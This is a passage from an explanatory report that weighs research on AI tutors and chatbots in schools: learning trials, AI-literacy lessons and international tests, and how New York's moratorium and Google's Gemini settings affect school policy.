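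The measure closest to learning was whether pupils then correctly answered the first question of the next unit on their own. Of those who had supervised AI help, 66.2 percent did, compared with 60.7 percent after a human tutor and 56.2 percent after a written hint. The AI's lead over written hints is well supported, but its lead over human tutors could be chance, as the plausible range runs from 1.4 points in the human tutors' favour to 12.4 in the AI's. The next unit built directly on the last one, so the figures are weak evidence of what pupils remembered months later. Eedi's *Launched* calls the findings "signposts, not conclusions" and announces a larger trial.

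A school can also use AI without having pupils interact with it. In an American trial with 900 tutors and 1,800 pupils, an AI program suggested what tutors might say next. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports that pupils became about 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic, and that the least experienced tutors' pupils gained most.

### A tutor that pupils could ignore

Oreopoulos and Low studied a much more ordinary arrangement, in which pupils could choose whether to use an AI tutor beside their exercises. The tutor was Khan Academy's Khanmigo, which asks guiding questions and withholds answers. For two school years, pupils who were behind in maths at 18 Tennessee middle schools used the Khan Academy site in daily remedial sessions. The researchers randomly chose which grades in each school would take part. The other grades kept their usual mix of small-group teaching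 and other maths software.

Pupils in the Khan Academy grades gained about 0.06 standard deviations in a year, and 0.08 in the second year. The estimated gain from a full year of active participation was 0.14, the figure the site's founder, Sal Khan, emphasised in his response. But earlier research had found similar gains from Khan Academy practice without AI.

The AI may have added so little because pupils made little use of it. Records of their messages show that 96 percent tried Khanmigo at least once, but the typical pupil wrote to it on only a third of practice days and in 17 percent of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Only about one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that a keen student could already use the technology as a good tutor, but "most students don't use it that way."

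This trial found no sign that a hint-giving tutor harms 11- to 14-year-olds in a supervised room. It also gives schools little reason to pay for the AI part, since the learning gains seem to have come from the practice. Khan Academy has since redesigned the program so that the tutor starts by itself, and the trial doesn't show whether that version works better.

In the same district, Oreopoulos and colleagues ran a shorter trial that better isolates the AI's effect. All pupils used the same maths software for one class period in March 2026, but only some had an AI tutor in it. The researchers also randomly chose which pupils had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on.

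Pupils with the AI worked more slowly and answered fewer questions, but got more of them right and recovered better from mistakes. A week later, on a test without AI, they had no clear overall advantage. The most promising result was on the first type of exercise pupils had practised, where those with both the AI and the three-in-a-row rule scored about 3 percentage points higher than those with the rule alone, though the difference was only marginally significant.

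Under the rule, a pupil who gets an answer out of the tutor still has to solve the next two problems alone, which gives pupils a reason to ask how a step works. A teacher could get much the same effect with a short paper quiz after each session.

### The little that is known about children under 13

The Tennessee trials included sixth-graders, who are 11 or 12, and some of the seventh-graders in Tennessee and Sierra Leone were also under 13. Their results were averaged with those of older pupils. Two American studies of only sixth-graders tested Coursemojo, a program that asks pupils questions about the texts they are reading in class and gives feedback on their written answers.

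In Tennessee, pupils in schools with Coursemojo scored about 8 points higher on the state's English test than similar pupils without it. Walker and colleagues report that pupils in the second study scored 10.5 points higher on a state reading test but did no better on another widely used test. The two studies covered more than 4,800 pupils in 25 schools. They are the best evidence that younger pupils can benefit from AI in reading and writing, but neither was randomized. A school that adopts a new program may also have more motivated teachers or be making other changes, and researchers can only partly correct for these differences.

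There is almost no evidence on children who are still learning to read. *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) reports two randomized trials of an AI reading tutor with about 350 elementary pupils in two high-poverty American districts. One district used the tutor during after-school homework time. The other used it in class with the youngest grades, according to Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026). Pupils were supposed to have two 30-minute sessions a week.

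Nearly half of the children left to work alone never used the program. Average use was 2.18 minutes a week in one district and 5.23 in the other, K-12 Dive reported. For other children, encouragement from an adult beside them added 1 to 4.4 minutes a week but did not improve their reading.

AI for Education's *AI Tutors and Students* argues that the reading scores show very little because the children barely used the tool. All the children were also assigned the same AI tutor, and the trials compared only two ways of offering it. Even if every child had used it for an hour a week, the comparison could not have shown whether they learned more or less than they would have with a book and a teacher. The trials do show that a seven-year-old given a laptop and a half-hour slot will often do something other than use the tutor.

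An older experiment with 69 beginners aged 10 to 17, some of them of primary age, tested an AI program that wrote computer code. Those who used it did far better than the comparison group during training, by 1.67 standard deviations, but no better on a test without it immediately afterwards. A week later they were slightly ahead on one task. The program helped their performance far more than their learning, but they learned no less than the comparison group. The trial had too few participants to show whether the 10-year-olds differed from the 17-year-olds.

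Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, looked for signs of AI use in the records of an American maths platform. They compared problems that were easy to type into a chatbot with problems that were harder to enter because they depended on a graph. If pupils were using AI to skip work, they should have started finishing the first kind faster. After ChatGPT's release, time on those problems fell by 31.3 percent among high-school pupils and 9 percent among middle-school pupils, with no detectable change in grade 5.

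On supervised tests, the odds of a correct answer to the easily typed problems also fell by about 25 percent relative to the graph problems. If pupils had previously got 75 percent right, they would now get about 69 percent. The study was observational, so pupils' habits may have changed for other reasons. But among college students the drop in time disappeared under supervision, which is hard to explain if they had become quicker at maths.

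The simplest explanation for the grade 5 result is that few ten-year-olds were using chatbots for maths during those years, though it could also mean that they are less inclined to cheat. The result therefore doesn't show what would happen if a school gave them chatbots.

### Whether results from teenagers carry over

Most of the tools in these trials require pupils to type a question, read the reply and decide what to do with it, so the pupils must already be able to read. A first-grader who is still sounding out words cannot use a written hint, and different tools would help or harm her. A program that reads the story aloud would remove the practice she needs, but one that listens to her read and gives her time to try would preserve it.

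The principle probably carries over to young children, because they also need to do a thing many times before it becomes easy. The risk from a tool that gives answers could be greater for them, since a 16-year-old who relies on a chatbot has already done years of arithmetic without one. Young children may also find it harder to resist asking for the answer, as Nordtun argued. But these are inferences from how learning works, and no trial has measured how large the loss would be at age seven or whether a tool that gives hints would prevent it.

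Results from maths may not carry over to writing either, because a maths problem usually has one right answer that a program can check, and an essay does not. The LearnLM team warned that its results were limited evidence for subjects such as history and literature. The Coursemojo studies are valuable partly because they concern reading and writing.

These studies tested models that companies have since replaced with much stronger ones. The Turkish and Nigerian pupils used GPT-4, the English note-taking study used the even older GPT-3.5, and the British tutor was based on Gemini 2.0 Flash. Newer models make fewer mistakes and can explain things better, so a well-designed tutor may now be more useful than the trials suggest. But they can also complete almost any school assignment, which makes it easier for pupils to avoid doing the work themselves. As models improve, the evidence on AI errors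 therefore goes out of date much faster than the evidence on pupils' effort.

### What the reviews of the research found

In March 2026, *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, a review from Stanford's AI Hub for Education, found only 20 studies that could separate the effects of AI from other causes. None of them tested student use in American K-12 schools. By November, Walker and colleagues had expanded the review to 52 studies, 42 of which concerned student use. Five of the new studies tested student use in American K-12 schools, but most of the new research still involved college students.

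Walker and colleagues concluded that AI is more likely to help when students use it to understand something than when they use it to produce work, though neither use has consistent effects. They found no evidence on whether gains last long term. Their cut-off was June 2026, so they did not include the two-year Khanmigo trial published in August. That trial found a small gain but did not establish how much of it was due to the AI.

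Contractor and Reyes gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it, and allowed some of them to use AI. On a test without AI, those students scored 0.28 standard deviations higher than the others immediately afterwards and 0.21 higher a week later, although the later result was less certain. Most had used ChatGPT mainly to explain things. The few who had it do the work submitted much better essays at first, but a week later they wrote no better than students who had not been allowed to use it.

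That last comparison is weaker than it looks because students chose how to use AI, and those who used it only to write for them made up 9 percent of the users, or roughly seven people. The main result is stronger, and it counts against the claim that an ordinary chatbot always reduces learning. But the participants were volunteers at a selective college, working under supervision toward a test they knew was coming, so their incentives differed from those of a 13-year-old rushing to finish homework.

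Across the 14 other trials they compared, Contractor and Reyes found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations on tests taken without AI. *LLAMA LIMA* (Strohmaier, Bödefeld and colleagues, 2026), a review of maths studies updated every two months, found a larger gain of 0.52 across 37 studies. Contractor and Reyes accepted only randomized trials with at least 50 students, a comparison group without AI and a final test without it. *LLAMA LIMA* has looser rules and also counts AI that helps a teacher prepare lessons as supporting learning, even if pupils never use it.

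Strohmaier and colleagues also found somewhat larger effects in primary schools than at other levels. This is the most favourable statistic for younger children, but it is a poor basis for giving them chatbots. The evidence for the difference was only moderate, and some of the difference may come from how primary teachers organised their lessons, since effects were also larger where AI supplemented a teacher's instruction and where pupils worked in groups or with a teacher or tutor.

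Earlier reviews deserve even more caution. In April 2026, a journal's editors retracted a widely cited review that had reported large benefits from ChatGPT, because of discrepancies in the analysis. Strohmaier and colleagues report that an audit of 14 other reviews of AI in education found serious problems in all of them. The averages are useful for checking whether a single trial is unusual, but a head teacher cannot use them to decide whether to allow a particular tool in fifth grade.

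The most alarming headlines came from a study by Kosmyna and colleagues, which recorded people's brain activity as they wrote essays with ChatGPT, a search engine or no tools. Of the ChatGPT users, 83 percent could not quote from the essay they had just written, compared with 11 percent of the others. The 55 participants were all adults, either students or university staff. Critics have objected to the small sample and to claims that the recordings show harm to the brain. Lower activity during a task may only mean that the person is doing less of it. The quotation result is consistent with the crutch explanation, but the study did not measure children's learning, so it is weak support for a rule about primary schools.

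### What this means for withholding AI and for supervised use

The Turkish trial is the strongest evidence for withholding AI, provided "AI" means ordinary chatbots that supply answers during practice. The maths-platform records support the same conclusion. The Tennessee results also support waiting, but for a different reason. If practice software without AI brings the same gains, a school loses little by leaving the AI out for a year.

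Supporters of supervised use can reply that few of them want to give children an unrestricted chatbot. In Turkey the loss disappeared when the tool gave hints and used teachers' guidance. In Nigeria and Sierra Leone pupils gained when teachers set the task and stayed involved, and in the British trial pupils did at least as well with a supervised AI tutor as with a human one. New York's rule treats all these tools alike through eighth grade, so it also blocks the kind that seems to work.

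Supporters of a pause can reasonably reply that pupils in the positive trials often got extra lessons, a carefully planned programme or a teacher checking every message, which few schools could sustain. When Tennessee schools simply provided a well-designed tutor in supervised sessions, most pupils made little use of it. Mamdani slightly overstated the lack of independent evidence, because Oreopoulos and Low had no funding from Khan Academy and found a gain. But they could not attribute the gain to the AI, so his main point largely holds.

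Harm seems to depend on design and supervision, though the evidence is stronger for maths than for other subjects, and stronger for 15-year-olds than for 11-year-olds. A tool is less risky if pupils must attempt the problem first, if it explains more than it solves, and if they soon have to work without it. New York's high-school pilots, with their short sessions and teacher-chosen texts, resemble the safer kind. Some of the general-purpose tools on CARNET's list for 11-year-olds look more like GPT Base, although using them for an hour a week to discuss their faults is different from using them to practise fractions.

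The evidence supports Støre's warning about uncritical use better than it supports Norway's limit at the end of grade 7. The Coursemojo and Sierra Leone results suggest that some pupils aged 11 to 13 can learn with AI when a teacher organises the work. No trial evidence supports either a ban or chatbot use for six- to ten-year-olds. Waiting is the more cautious choice for them because schools already know how to teach reading without AI, and a mistake in the first years of reading is hard to undo.

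Restricting pupils' use of AI also doesn't remove the risk from teachers' use. In a trial in Turkey in the spring of 2025, researchers gave some of 193 teachers an AI assistant for planning lessons and writing materials. Nobody told their 2,816 pupils, who were in grades 5 to 12, about the assistant. Walker and colleagues report that pupils whose teachers had it became less motivated and less confident. Average exam scores did not change overall, but scores fell among pupils whose teachers had been getting below-average results.

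The teachers mostly had AI generate teaching materials, which they used with few changes. Alp Sungu, who also worked on the earlier Turkish trial, told FutureEd that teachers may be using AI to replace their own work, much as pupils use it as an "answer machine". This is only one trial in one chain of private schools, and a trial in England found that ChatGPT saved teachers about 25 minutes of preparation a week with no detectable loss in the quality of their lesson plans. Still, none of the three policies stops teachers from planning lessons with AI, so pupils whose schools ban chatbots may still be given worksheets written by one.

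## Does teaching children about AI make them better users of it?

Lessons in AI literacy can change what pupils know about how AI works, how well they judge its output, and how they use it unsupervised, but they may change only pupils' knowledge. For example, a sixth-grader who has taken an AI course can explain why a chatbot invents facts. That evening she asks one for three causes of the First World War and copies out all three, though one is doubtful. She may not have noticed the doubtful one, or she may have noticed and copied it anyway because it was late.

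The case for early courses depends on the other two outcomes. Bilić defended Croatia's courses by pointing out that children already use AI, and Buery worried about what untaught children would do with it at home. A course that taught pupils to define a prompt but left them just as ready to copy an answer might still be a decent science lesson, but it would not address either man's concern. The European Commission's *Friend or foe?* (2026) likewise concludes that the effect of generative AI on learning depends on how pupils use it.

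### What researchers usually measure

Lessons about AI clearly raise scores on measures of AI literacy. *The Effects of K‐12 Artificial Intelligence Education in Enhancing AI Literacy* (2026), a meta-analysis of 57 results from 16 studies, found an average gain of 0.89 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 81st. An earlier review of 64 Korean studies, *Meta-analysis on effects of artificial intelligence education in K-12 South Korean classrooms*, found almost the same gain, 0.90.

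These effects are about nine times the median for education programmes, which is suspiciously large. The most likely explanation is that the tests covered material that only one group had studied. The average is good evidence that children can learn the content of an AI course, but it doesn't show that they use chatbots any differently.

Other studies rely on pupils' ratings of themselves. *AI Literacy, Safety Awareness, and STEM Career Aspirations of Australian Secondary Students* (2026) evaluated one-off workshops largely by changes in self-reported knowledge and confidence. Such ratings are a poor substitute for a test, since *How to Assess AI Literacy* (2026) found that teachers' ratings of their own AI literacy did not match their results on objective measures. Higher confidence may even reflect overestimation. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap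 in Reverse* describes research in which the more AI-literate users overestimated their own performance the most.

Four recent studies show in more detail what lessons can change. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) recorded what pupils did while they worked with a chatbot. *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) recorded whether older students accepted its answers. *When AI Is—and Is Not—Needed* (Erbaş and Topçubaşı, 2026) and *A Structured Unplugged Approach for Foundational AI Literacy in Primary Education* (Carrisi, Marras and Vergallo, 2025) tested what younger children understood.

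| Researchers in | Pupils | Teaching | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 116, aged 13 to 15 | One two-hour workshop | Classes without the workshop | Asked a follow-up question after using a poor prompt: 59% against 28% |
| Estonia | 36, aged 18 to 19 | A text that took about four minutes to read | A short general text | Accepted wrong answers: 49% against 56%; rejected correct ones: 37% against 19% |
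| Türkiye | 93 third-graders | Eight weeks, about 14 to 18 hours | Usual lessons | Much higher scores on AI literacy tasks |
| Italy | 31 fifth-graders | Three two-hour modules, then a test | Nothing | Better use of terms and clearer reasoning, by the researchers' assessment |

Two of the four studies therefore measured behaviour of some kind, and only the French study did so with pupils under 16. None of the four followed pupils doing homework unsupervised, the situation Bilić and Buery had in mind. Researchers could get closer to it by using records like those from the American maths platform to check whether pupils who had taken a course were less likely to rush through problems that are easy to type into a chatbot.

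### A workshop that changed what pupils did

In an earlier study by Abdelghani and colleagues, 63 French middle-school pupils used ChatGPT for six science tasks without any training. Experts considered some of the answers poor, but the pupils rated 71.4 percent of those as clear and useful, and only 22 percent of the pupils ever asked a follow-up question, according to AI for Education's *The AI Confidence Trap*.

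The workshop that Clerc and colleagues tested began by explaining how chatbots generate text and why a fluent answer can be wrong. The class discussed common faults in chatbot answers. Small groups then received a goal and a prompt, guessed whether the prompt would work, tried it, judged the answer and revised the prompt if necessary. None of these activities used the science problems that came later.

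Two days later, pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot's help and wrote the final answers in their own words. Each problem came with a suggested prompt. Half of the prompts left out information the chatbot needed, and nobody told the pupils this.

Pupils who had attended the workshop accepted 51.5 percent of the poor prompts, compared with 66.7 percent for the others. When they accepted one, they were about twice as likely to ask the chatbot a follow-up question. Their final answers scored an average of 11.4 out of 20, against 10.3. Because pupils had the chatbot throughout, these scores reflect how well they performed with its help, and the study doesn't show whether they learned any more science.

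This is an encouraging result for two hours of teaching. But the researchers assigned whole classes according to the timetable, so the groups may have differed from the start, for instance in science ability. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test, and if they were the less interested ones, the workshop would look more effective than it was. Pupils also had to remember what they learned for only two days.

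The study also left out checking an answer against another source and deciding not to use AI, two skills that matter a great deal at home. A pupil could ask excellent follow-up questions and still have the chatbot do her homework. New York's two required modules total 90 minutes, so the French workshop is a fair guide to what they might achieve, provided they include similar practice.

Puppart and Aru's experiment in Estonia shows how a lesson can go wrong. They randomly assigned final-year students to receive either a text on how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it, or only a general introduction. The students then saw eight maths puzzles, each with a recommendation from ChatGPT. Four of the recommendations were wrong.

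The longer text did not clearly reduce the number of wrong answers that students accepted, but it made them reject correct answers about twice as often. They seem to have become more suspicious without getting better at telling good answers from bad ones. The study had 36 participants, so the estimates are rough, and four minutes of reading is much less than a course. But many school assemblies and posters about AI offer no more than that, and a general warning that chatbots make mistakes could easily have the same effect.

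The French pupils who had no workshop had a similar problem. Their answers scored about 4 points out of 20 lower when they replaced a good prompt with their own than when they kept a good one. Pupils who had practised rewriting prompts showed no such drop.

### Learning about AI without using it

A class can learn a fair amount about chatbots with paper and a few cups. *LLMs Unplugged* (2026) is a set of screen-free activities about large language models, the systems behind chatbots. It builds on *CS Unplugged*, which has taught computing without computers for more than two decades but, like similar collections, includes little about how machines generate text. One idea suited to screen-free teaching is the n-gram model, which picks each word based on the word or few words before it.

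Pupils can build a simple language model from two sentences, "The dog chased the cat. The cat chased the mouse." They label a cup for each word and add a slip for each word or full stop that follows it in the text. The cup for "the" gets four slips: "dog", "cat", "cat" and "mouse". The cup for "chased" gets two slips, both reading "the". To write a new sentence, a pupil starts with "the", draws a slip from its cup, writes down the word and puts the slip back. She then draws from the new word's cup, and continues this way until she draws a full stop.

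A pupil who draws from the cup for "the" will get "cat" half the time, because "cat" follows "the" twice as often as "dog" or "mouse" does. Eventually someone in the class will produce "The dog chased the mouse," which is a good sentence but describes something that never happened in the story. The cups record only which words follow which, so pupils can see how a machine might write something fluent and false without intending to deceive.

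A modern chatbot uses far more text than one previous word, and companies train it further to give useful answers. A teacher has to explain this too, or pupils may dismiss correct answers because they think chatbots only pick words at random, as some of the Estonian students did.

Studies of mostly screen-free AI teaching have so far concentrated on programs that sort things, not on chatbots. In the course that Carrisi and colleagues tested, fifth-graders worked out rules for which creatures belonged to a family of monsters. They tended to start with one feature, such as hair, and then combine several when it failed for some monsters. They then tried their rules on new monsters. In a later lesson, they sorted poisonous from harmless mushrooms and walked through a decision tree on the floor.

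The children enjoyed the course, and the researchers reported that they used the terms better and gave clearer reasons for their classifications. But there was no comparison class, only 23 of the 31 children completed the final test, and only one of the test's seven exercises repeated a question from the start of the course. The study shows that ten-year-olds can follow such lessons, but it provides little evidence of how much the lessons improved their understanding. The course wasn't entirely screen-free, since the first module included AI for Oceans, one of the games on CARNET's list.

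Erbaş and Topçubaşı had a comparison group and taught for much longer. Their third-graders built LEGO devices, some that followed fixed rules and others that used a program the children had trained to recognise body poses. In one task, the children sorted recycling by striking a pose for paper, plastic or glass, then had to explain that the program recognised only the pose, not the material. When the program failed with a different child, they gave it more varied examples. They also had to say whether each problem needed AI or just a push button.

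The course accounted for about 63 percent of the variation in final AI literacy scores that remained after accounting for earlier scores. This effect is very large, and some of it must come from testing one group on ideas the other had never encountered. All four classes were also in the same school. Still, the eight- and nine-year-olds improved on the test at judging when AI is unnecessary.

Schools that restrict chatbots can therefore still teach AI literacy, or at least the knowledge part of it. The cups, the monsters and the LEGO devices all work without generative AI, so schools in New York and Norway could use them.

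It's less clear whether pupils can learn to use a chatbot well without practising on one. Pupils practised with a chatbot in the French workshop, which changed their behaviour, but not with the Estonian text, which didn't help. But the workshop also lasted about 30 times as long and involved teachers and discussion, so any of these differences could explain the results. A trial could settle much of this by giving half the classes the French workshop and the other half a paper version of the same length, with printed chatbot answers to criticise, then giving both groups the same problems a few months later.

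### A common framework and two international tests

On 18 June 2026, the day before Støre announced the Norwegian recommendation, the European Commission and the OECD presented a common framework for AI literacy in primary and secondary schools. They had published a draft in May 2025 and received comments from more than 2,000 people in over 100 countries (OECD and European Commission, 2026).

PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission presents AI Literacy Framework with the OECD* lists the framework's four domains as engaging with AI, creating with AI, managing AI and shaping AI. Each domain is divided into competences, supported by the knowledge, skills and attitudes pupils need. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform counts 22 competences, while Singh, in *We finally have a definition*, counts 19. The higher number probably comes from the draft. Ethical matters such as privacy, fairness and misinformation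 run through all four domains, so a school can't deal with them in one separate lesson. The European Commission's *New AI Literacy Framework helps schools prepare learners* says the framework comes with practical examples for primary and secondary classes.

The framework is non-binding guidance. The phrase "creating with AI" suggests that pupils will use the tools at some stage, but the framework covers all of primary and secondary school, so this could wait until the later grades. Singh also mentions offline versions of activities for schools with few resources. A Norwegian fifth-grade teacher with plenty of tablets could use the same activities to comply with the country's restriction on AI in primary schools.

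The framework will also feed into an international test. In 2029, PISA will include a special assessment of media and AI literacy for 15-year-olds. The first draft of its design, by Vargas-Madriz, Piacentini and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating an Evolving Digital World*, describes five competences:

- reflecting and acting ethically and responsibly
- accessing and using media and AI
- analysing and evaluating content
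- participating and collaborating
- creating content

Some questions will be short. In one proposed task, "To Use AI or Not?", pupils read about several situations, such as practising a concept, and choose the ones in which they would use a chatbot. In another, they decide whether a picture is AI-generated and explain why. Longer tasks put them in a simulated environment with tools such as a browser, a messaging app or a chatbot. A pupil might get a message asking her to look into a news story. She would then open the page and search in other tabs to check whether the source is reliable.

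Vargas-Madriz and colleagues want the longer tasks because a pupil's answer to a multiple-choice question may differ from what she would do. The longer tasks make the test much better than a confidence survey, but a 15-year-old who knows she is being assessed will probably check a source more carefully than she would when rushing to finish an essay at night. "To Use AI or Not?" records only what pupils think they would do.

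PISA's 2029 media and AI results will appear around May 2031 if that round follows the same timetable as the 2025 one. The OECD (2026) published the main PISA 2025 results in September 2026 and plans to release the full results of that round's special test, on learning in a digital world, in May 2027. ICILS, an international study of computer skills among 13- and 14-year-olds, will set AI-related tasks in 2028, a year before PISA does. According to the IEA (2025), which runs the study, these tasks will be in the computational thinking section, which was optional in 2023 but will now be part of the assessment for every participating country.

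Both tests will help compare countries, but they won't show whether the Croatian courses work. If the courses still reach about 2 percent of pupils in 2029, a PISA sample of 6,000 Croatians would include only around 120 who had taken one. PISA's questionnaire may also cover how much pupils have learned about AI at school. That would help, but pupils who choose such a course may already be more careful than others.

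### Starting at 11 or waiting

The best reason to start at around 11 is that many children teach themselves to use AI before school teaches them. School leaders told New Zealand's Education Review Office that some pupils aged roughly 11 or 12 use AI despite age restrictions. These pupils mostly learn it from one another, so teachers and parents see little of it, and nearly four in ten parents of primary pupils did not know whether their child used AI at school. Rostan's *Your AILit Framework is Here!* cites surveys showing that 88 percent of Europeans aged 13 to 15 use AI tools at least several times a week. A first lesson at 13 would reach most of these pupils after they had formed their habits.

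This argument depends on a lesson at age 11 changing habits, but the best evidence of any change in behaviour comes from pupils at least two years older, measured two days after a workshop. Younger children might be easier to influence because their habits are newer, but they might equally forget the lesson by the time they use AI seriously.

The best reason to wait is that judging a chatbot's answer depends mostly on skills unrelated to AI. Andreas Schleicher, who heads PISA, said pupils have become worse at telling fact from opinion, coping with ambiguity and evaluating information critically (OECD, 2026). An 11-year-old who can't tell fact from opinion in a newspaper article won't be able to in a chatbot's answer either, even if she understands n-grams. An extra hour of careful reading may prepare her to use AI better than an hour of lessons about it.

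Schleicher also said that higher-performing pupils tend to be those who do not use AI. That gives schools some reason for caution, but good pupils may need less help, so the pattern doesn't establish that AI lowered anyone's results. Supporters of early lessons can just as fairly cite his conclusion that AI literacy could help pupils use the technology better.

The reading argument is strong against a compulsory AI course, because an hour on AI has to replace an hour of something else. It is weaker against the Croatian courses, which are an extra activity in primary school. Reading lessons can also include text written by a chatbot. A teacher who already has the class compare two newspaper reports of the same match could add a third, written by AI, without giving up any reading time.

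Opponents of early courses also object that knowledge of today's tools goes out of date quickly. In October 2024 Puppart and Aru could easily find puzzles meant for seventh- and eighth-graders that ChatGPT got wrong, but current models make far fewer such mistakes. Clerc and colleagues taught pupils to notice missing information in a prompt, but a newer chatbot may ask for it. A child who learns at 11 which buttons to press, or which sums a chatbot can't do, will have to unlearn much of it before she leaves school.

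Supporters reply that a good course teaches lasting principles. Vargas-Madriz and colleagues include "durable skills" in their description of AI literacy, and several ideas in these lessons seem durable: a program trained on narrow examples will fail on unusual ones, a fluent sentence can be false, and a pupil who hands a task to AI doesn't practise it. CARNET's exercise with red and green peppers should still work in ten years, but its list of 19 tools from August 2025 probably needed revising within a year.

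The reply is sound, but it weakens the case for starting early. If the principles last, a school can teach them at 13 about as well as at 11, and to pupils who read better. The reason to begin at 11 is then that children already use AI. Such use was common in the Croatian schools CARNET surveyed but undetectable in the American fifth-graders' maths records. A school could anonymously survey its own 11-year-olds about their use of AI before deciding how soon they need the lessons.

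## Can a school policy change what pupils do?

A school can only restrict AI where it controls the software. That control is limited because companies now build AI into the ordinary programs that schools use, and most pupils have a phone or computer at home. New York City has had to deal with both problems since its moratorium began in September 2026.

### Removing AI from programs that schools already use

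How easily a school can remove AI depends on where it sits in the software.

| Where the AI is | Example | What a school can do | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate website | ChatGPT | Block the address on school devices and networks | Use on phones and at home |
| A feature of an approved program | A chatbot inside a reading program | Switch it off, or ask the company to | Features that arrive with later updates |
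| Part of the program's main function | AI summaries above search results | Stop using the program | Nothing, but pupils lose the program too |
| Material on the open web | An AI-written page about volcanoes | Very little | Almost all of it |

New York's officials concentrated on AI features inside approved programs. They said they would disable the AI in 38 products with citywide contracts and drop any product whose maker could not turn it off. They did not publish the list, but Ailish Brady, the mayor's education adviser, named two of the products, the reading tutor Amira and the digital version of Houghton Mifflin Harcourt's reading curriculum. The publisher replied that its elementary curriculum, Into Reading, contained no student-facing AI. Amira's maker, whose tutor 222 city schools were using, asked the city what the policy meant for its product, Chalkbeat reported. Brady and the publisher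 may have been referring to different parts of the software, but a principal could not tell from their statements whether she had to change anything in her classrooms.

Education Week (2026) reported that the city would turn off the AI features on school-issued devices. If they are turned off only on those devices, a pupil who logs in to the same program on a family computer may still be able to use them.

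The chancellor, Kamar Samuels, acknowledged that schools might have more AI tools than the 38, partly because companies add AI to existing products through updates. He wanted companies to tell the city whenever they did so, according to Gould (2026), in *NYC students face AI ban in new school year*. This leaves the city relying on companies to report their own changes.

The city has more control over new purchases. Chalkbeat's *Kamar Samuels asks NYC schools to pause software purchases* (2026) described a summer freeze on buying software. When the city ended the freeze, it added an extra review for requests under $25,000, which principals can otherwise arrange directly with a company. But a review at the time of purchase does not catch a chatbot added to the software later.

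Some AI is also hard to separate from older technology. Victor Lee, a Stanford education professor, gave the example of predictive text, which used to rely on simpler software and now sometimes uses generative AI. Klein (2026), in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*, adds design features in Canva and PowerPoint, translation apps and programs that read text aloud. Lee expected odd cases that nobody foresaw when writing the policy. A translation app could be permitted for a New York pupil who is learning English but forbidden to a classmate who wants it for a Spanish exercise.

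Kelly Clancy, the parent campaigner who found New York's pause too weak, called it "a lazy argument" to say that because AI is everywhere, schools should not try to ban it. She is right that an incomplete restriction can still be useful. A button that writes a whole paragraph replaces nearly all of a pupil's thinking, whereas a phone that completes the word "tomorrow" replaces little. Lee thought that districts announcing bans probably meant tools that write whole passages. That would be a workable standard, but New York's rule covers all software with student-facing generative AI, so schools have to guess which small features the city will overlook.

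### How Google changed the settings twice in one term

On 10 August 2026, Google began switching on its Gemini chatbot by default for pupils of every age in Google Classroom, the program in which many schools set and collect work. It had previously done this only for pupils aged 18 and over. SmarterArticles' *Google Gemini in Classrooms* (2026) reports that more than 150 million pupils and teachers use Classroom. Derek Moore, the chief technology officer of a Californian school district, said of Google's AI changes, "It feels like we're the last to know."

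*Schools Caught Flat-Footed After Google Makes Gemini Chatbot Available to All Students* (Jiang, 2026) described districts deciding whether to allow or ban the chatbot. Pupils at Plymouth High School in Ohio first used Gemini on 28 August, in a social studies class where the teacher showed them how to write prompts. New York announced its moratorium five days later. Gemini was preinstalled on many pupils' laptops in New York. When a reporter asked whether the city would disable it, Brady did not answer directly, but campaigners said officials had privately told them the city would.

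On 3 November, Google announced that Gemini and several related services, previously on by default for school pupils, would be off until an administrator turned them on. This makes restrictions much easier to run, since schools no longer have to turn Gemini off themselves.

However, the list of services included Google Search, which now writes an AI summary above its results by default. Mir (2026), in *Google Forcing AI on Students Is BS*, an article for the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, explains that Google first tied Search to Gemini, so a school that refused AI would also lose Search. Google then separated them but made clear that Search would keep its AI, so a school can use Search without Gemini but not without generative AI. Jiang (2026), in *Google's New Rules Hand Schools Hard Choices About AI and Search*, wrote that schools would soon have to choose.

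Taken literally, New York's rule means that a sixth-grader looking up the Nile at school should not see an AI summary. The city could move younger pupils to another search engine, or have teachers and librarians give them a list of good websites. A list would suit a ten-year-old better than a 14-year-old with a research project. Los Angeles kept Search and told pupils not to interact with the summaries. Klein called this an imperfect solution because pupils find it hard to "unsee" an AI answer.

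The complaints continued after Google's announcement. NPR's *Why is Google cutting off search from AI-free schools?* (2026) found parents and educators frustrated and unsure of the company's motives. On 1 December, *Google's push for AI in schools sparks class action suit from parents* (Washenko, 2026) reported that parents had sued.

Clancy had argued in September that restrictions would push companies to remove the worst features from their products. Google's change of default fits her prediction, but schools across the country had complained to the company, so it is uncertain how much New York influenced the decision. A district that can withdraw a product from hundreds of thousands of pupils has more leverage than a small Norwegian municipality that follows the national advice and has to accept whatever settings the company offers.

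### Enforcement that relies on trust

New York announced no clear way to enforce the moratorium. Mamdani said he trusted teachers, principals and superintendents to follow it. Michael Mulgrew, the teachers' union leader, wanted the city to "start at the source" and deal with the companies, because otherwise teachers would have to work out whether a program broke the rule.

The disputes that became public between September and early December mostly concerned contracts, exceptions and Google's settings. It is unclear how many teachers went on using a favourite program, and the city will struggle to find out without some form of inspection. The Technology in Schools Coalition is due to report in April 2027. If reading scores do not change, it will need to know whether the moratorium made no difference or schools ignored it.

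A day before the school year began, the city was still working out which high schools would host the five AI pilots allowed as exceptions and how pupils would join them. Clancy called the pilots a "gift" to the technology industry and wanted them out of schools altogether.

Teachers had most wanted the city's policy to settle the question of homework. Government Technology reported that officials had promised in March to provide more information on academic integrity. Six months later, the new policy gave no more specific guidance on how to respond when pupils used AI outside school.

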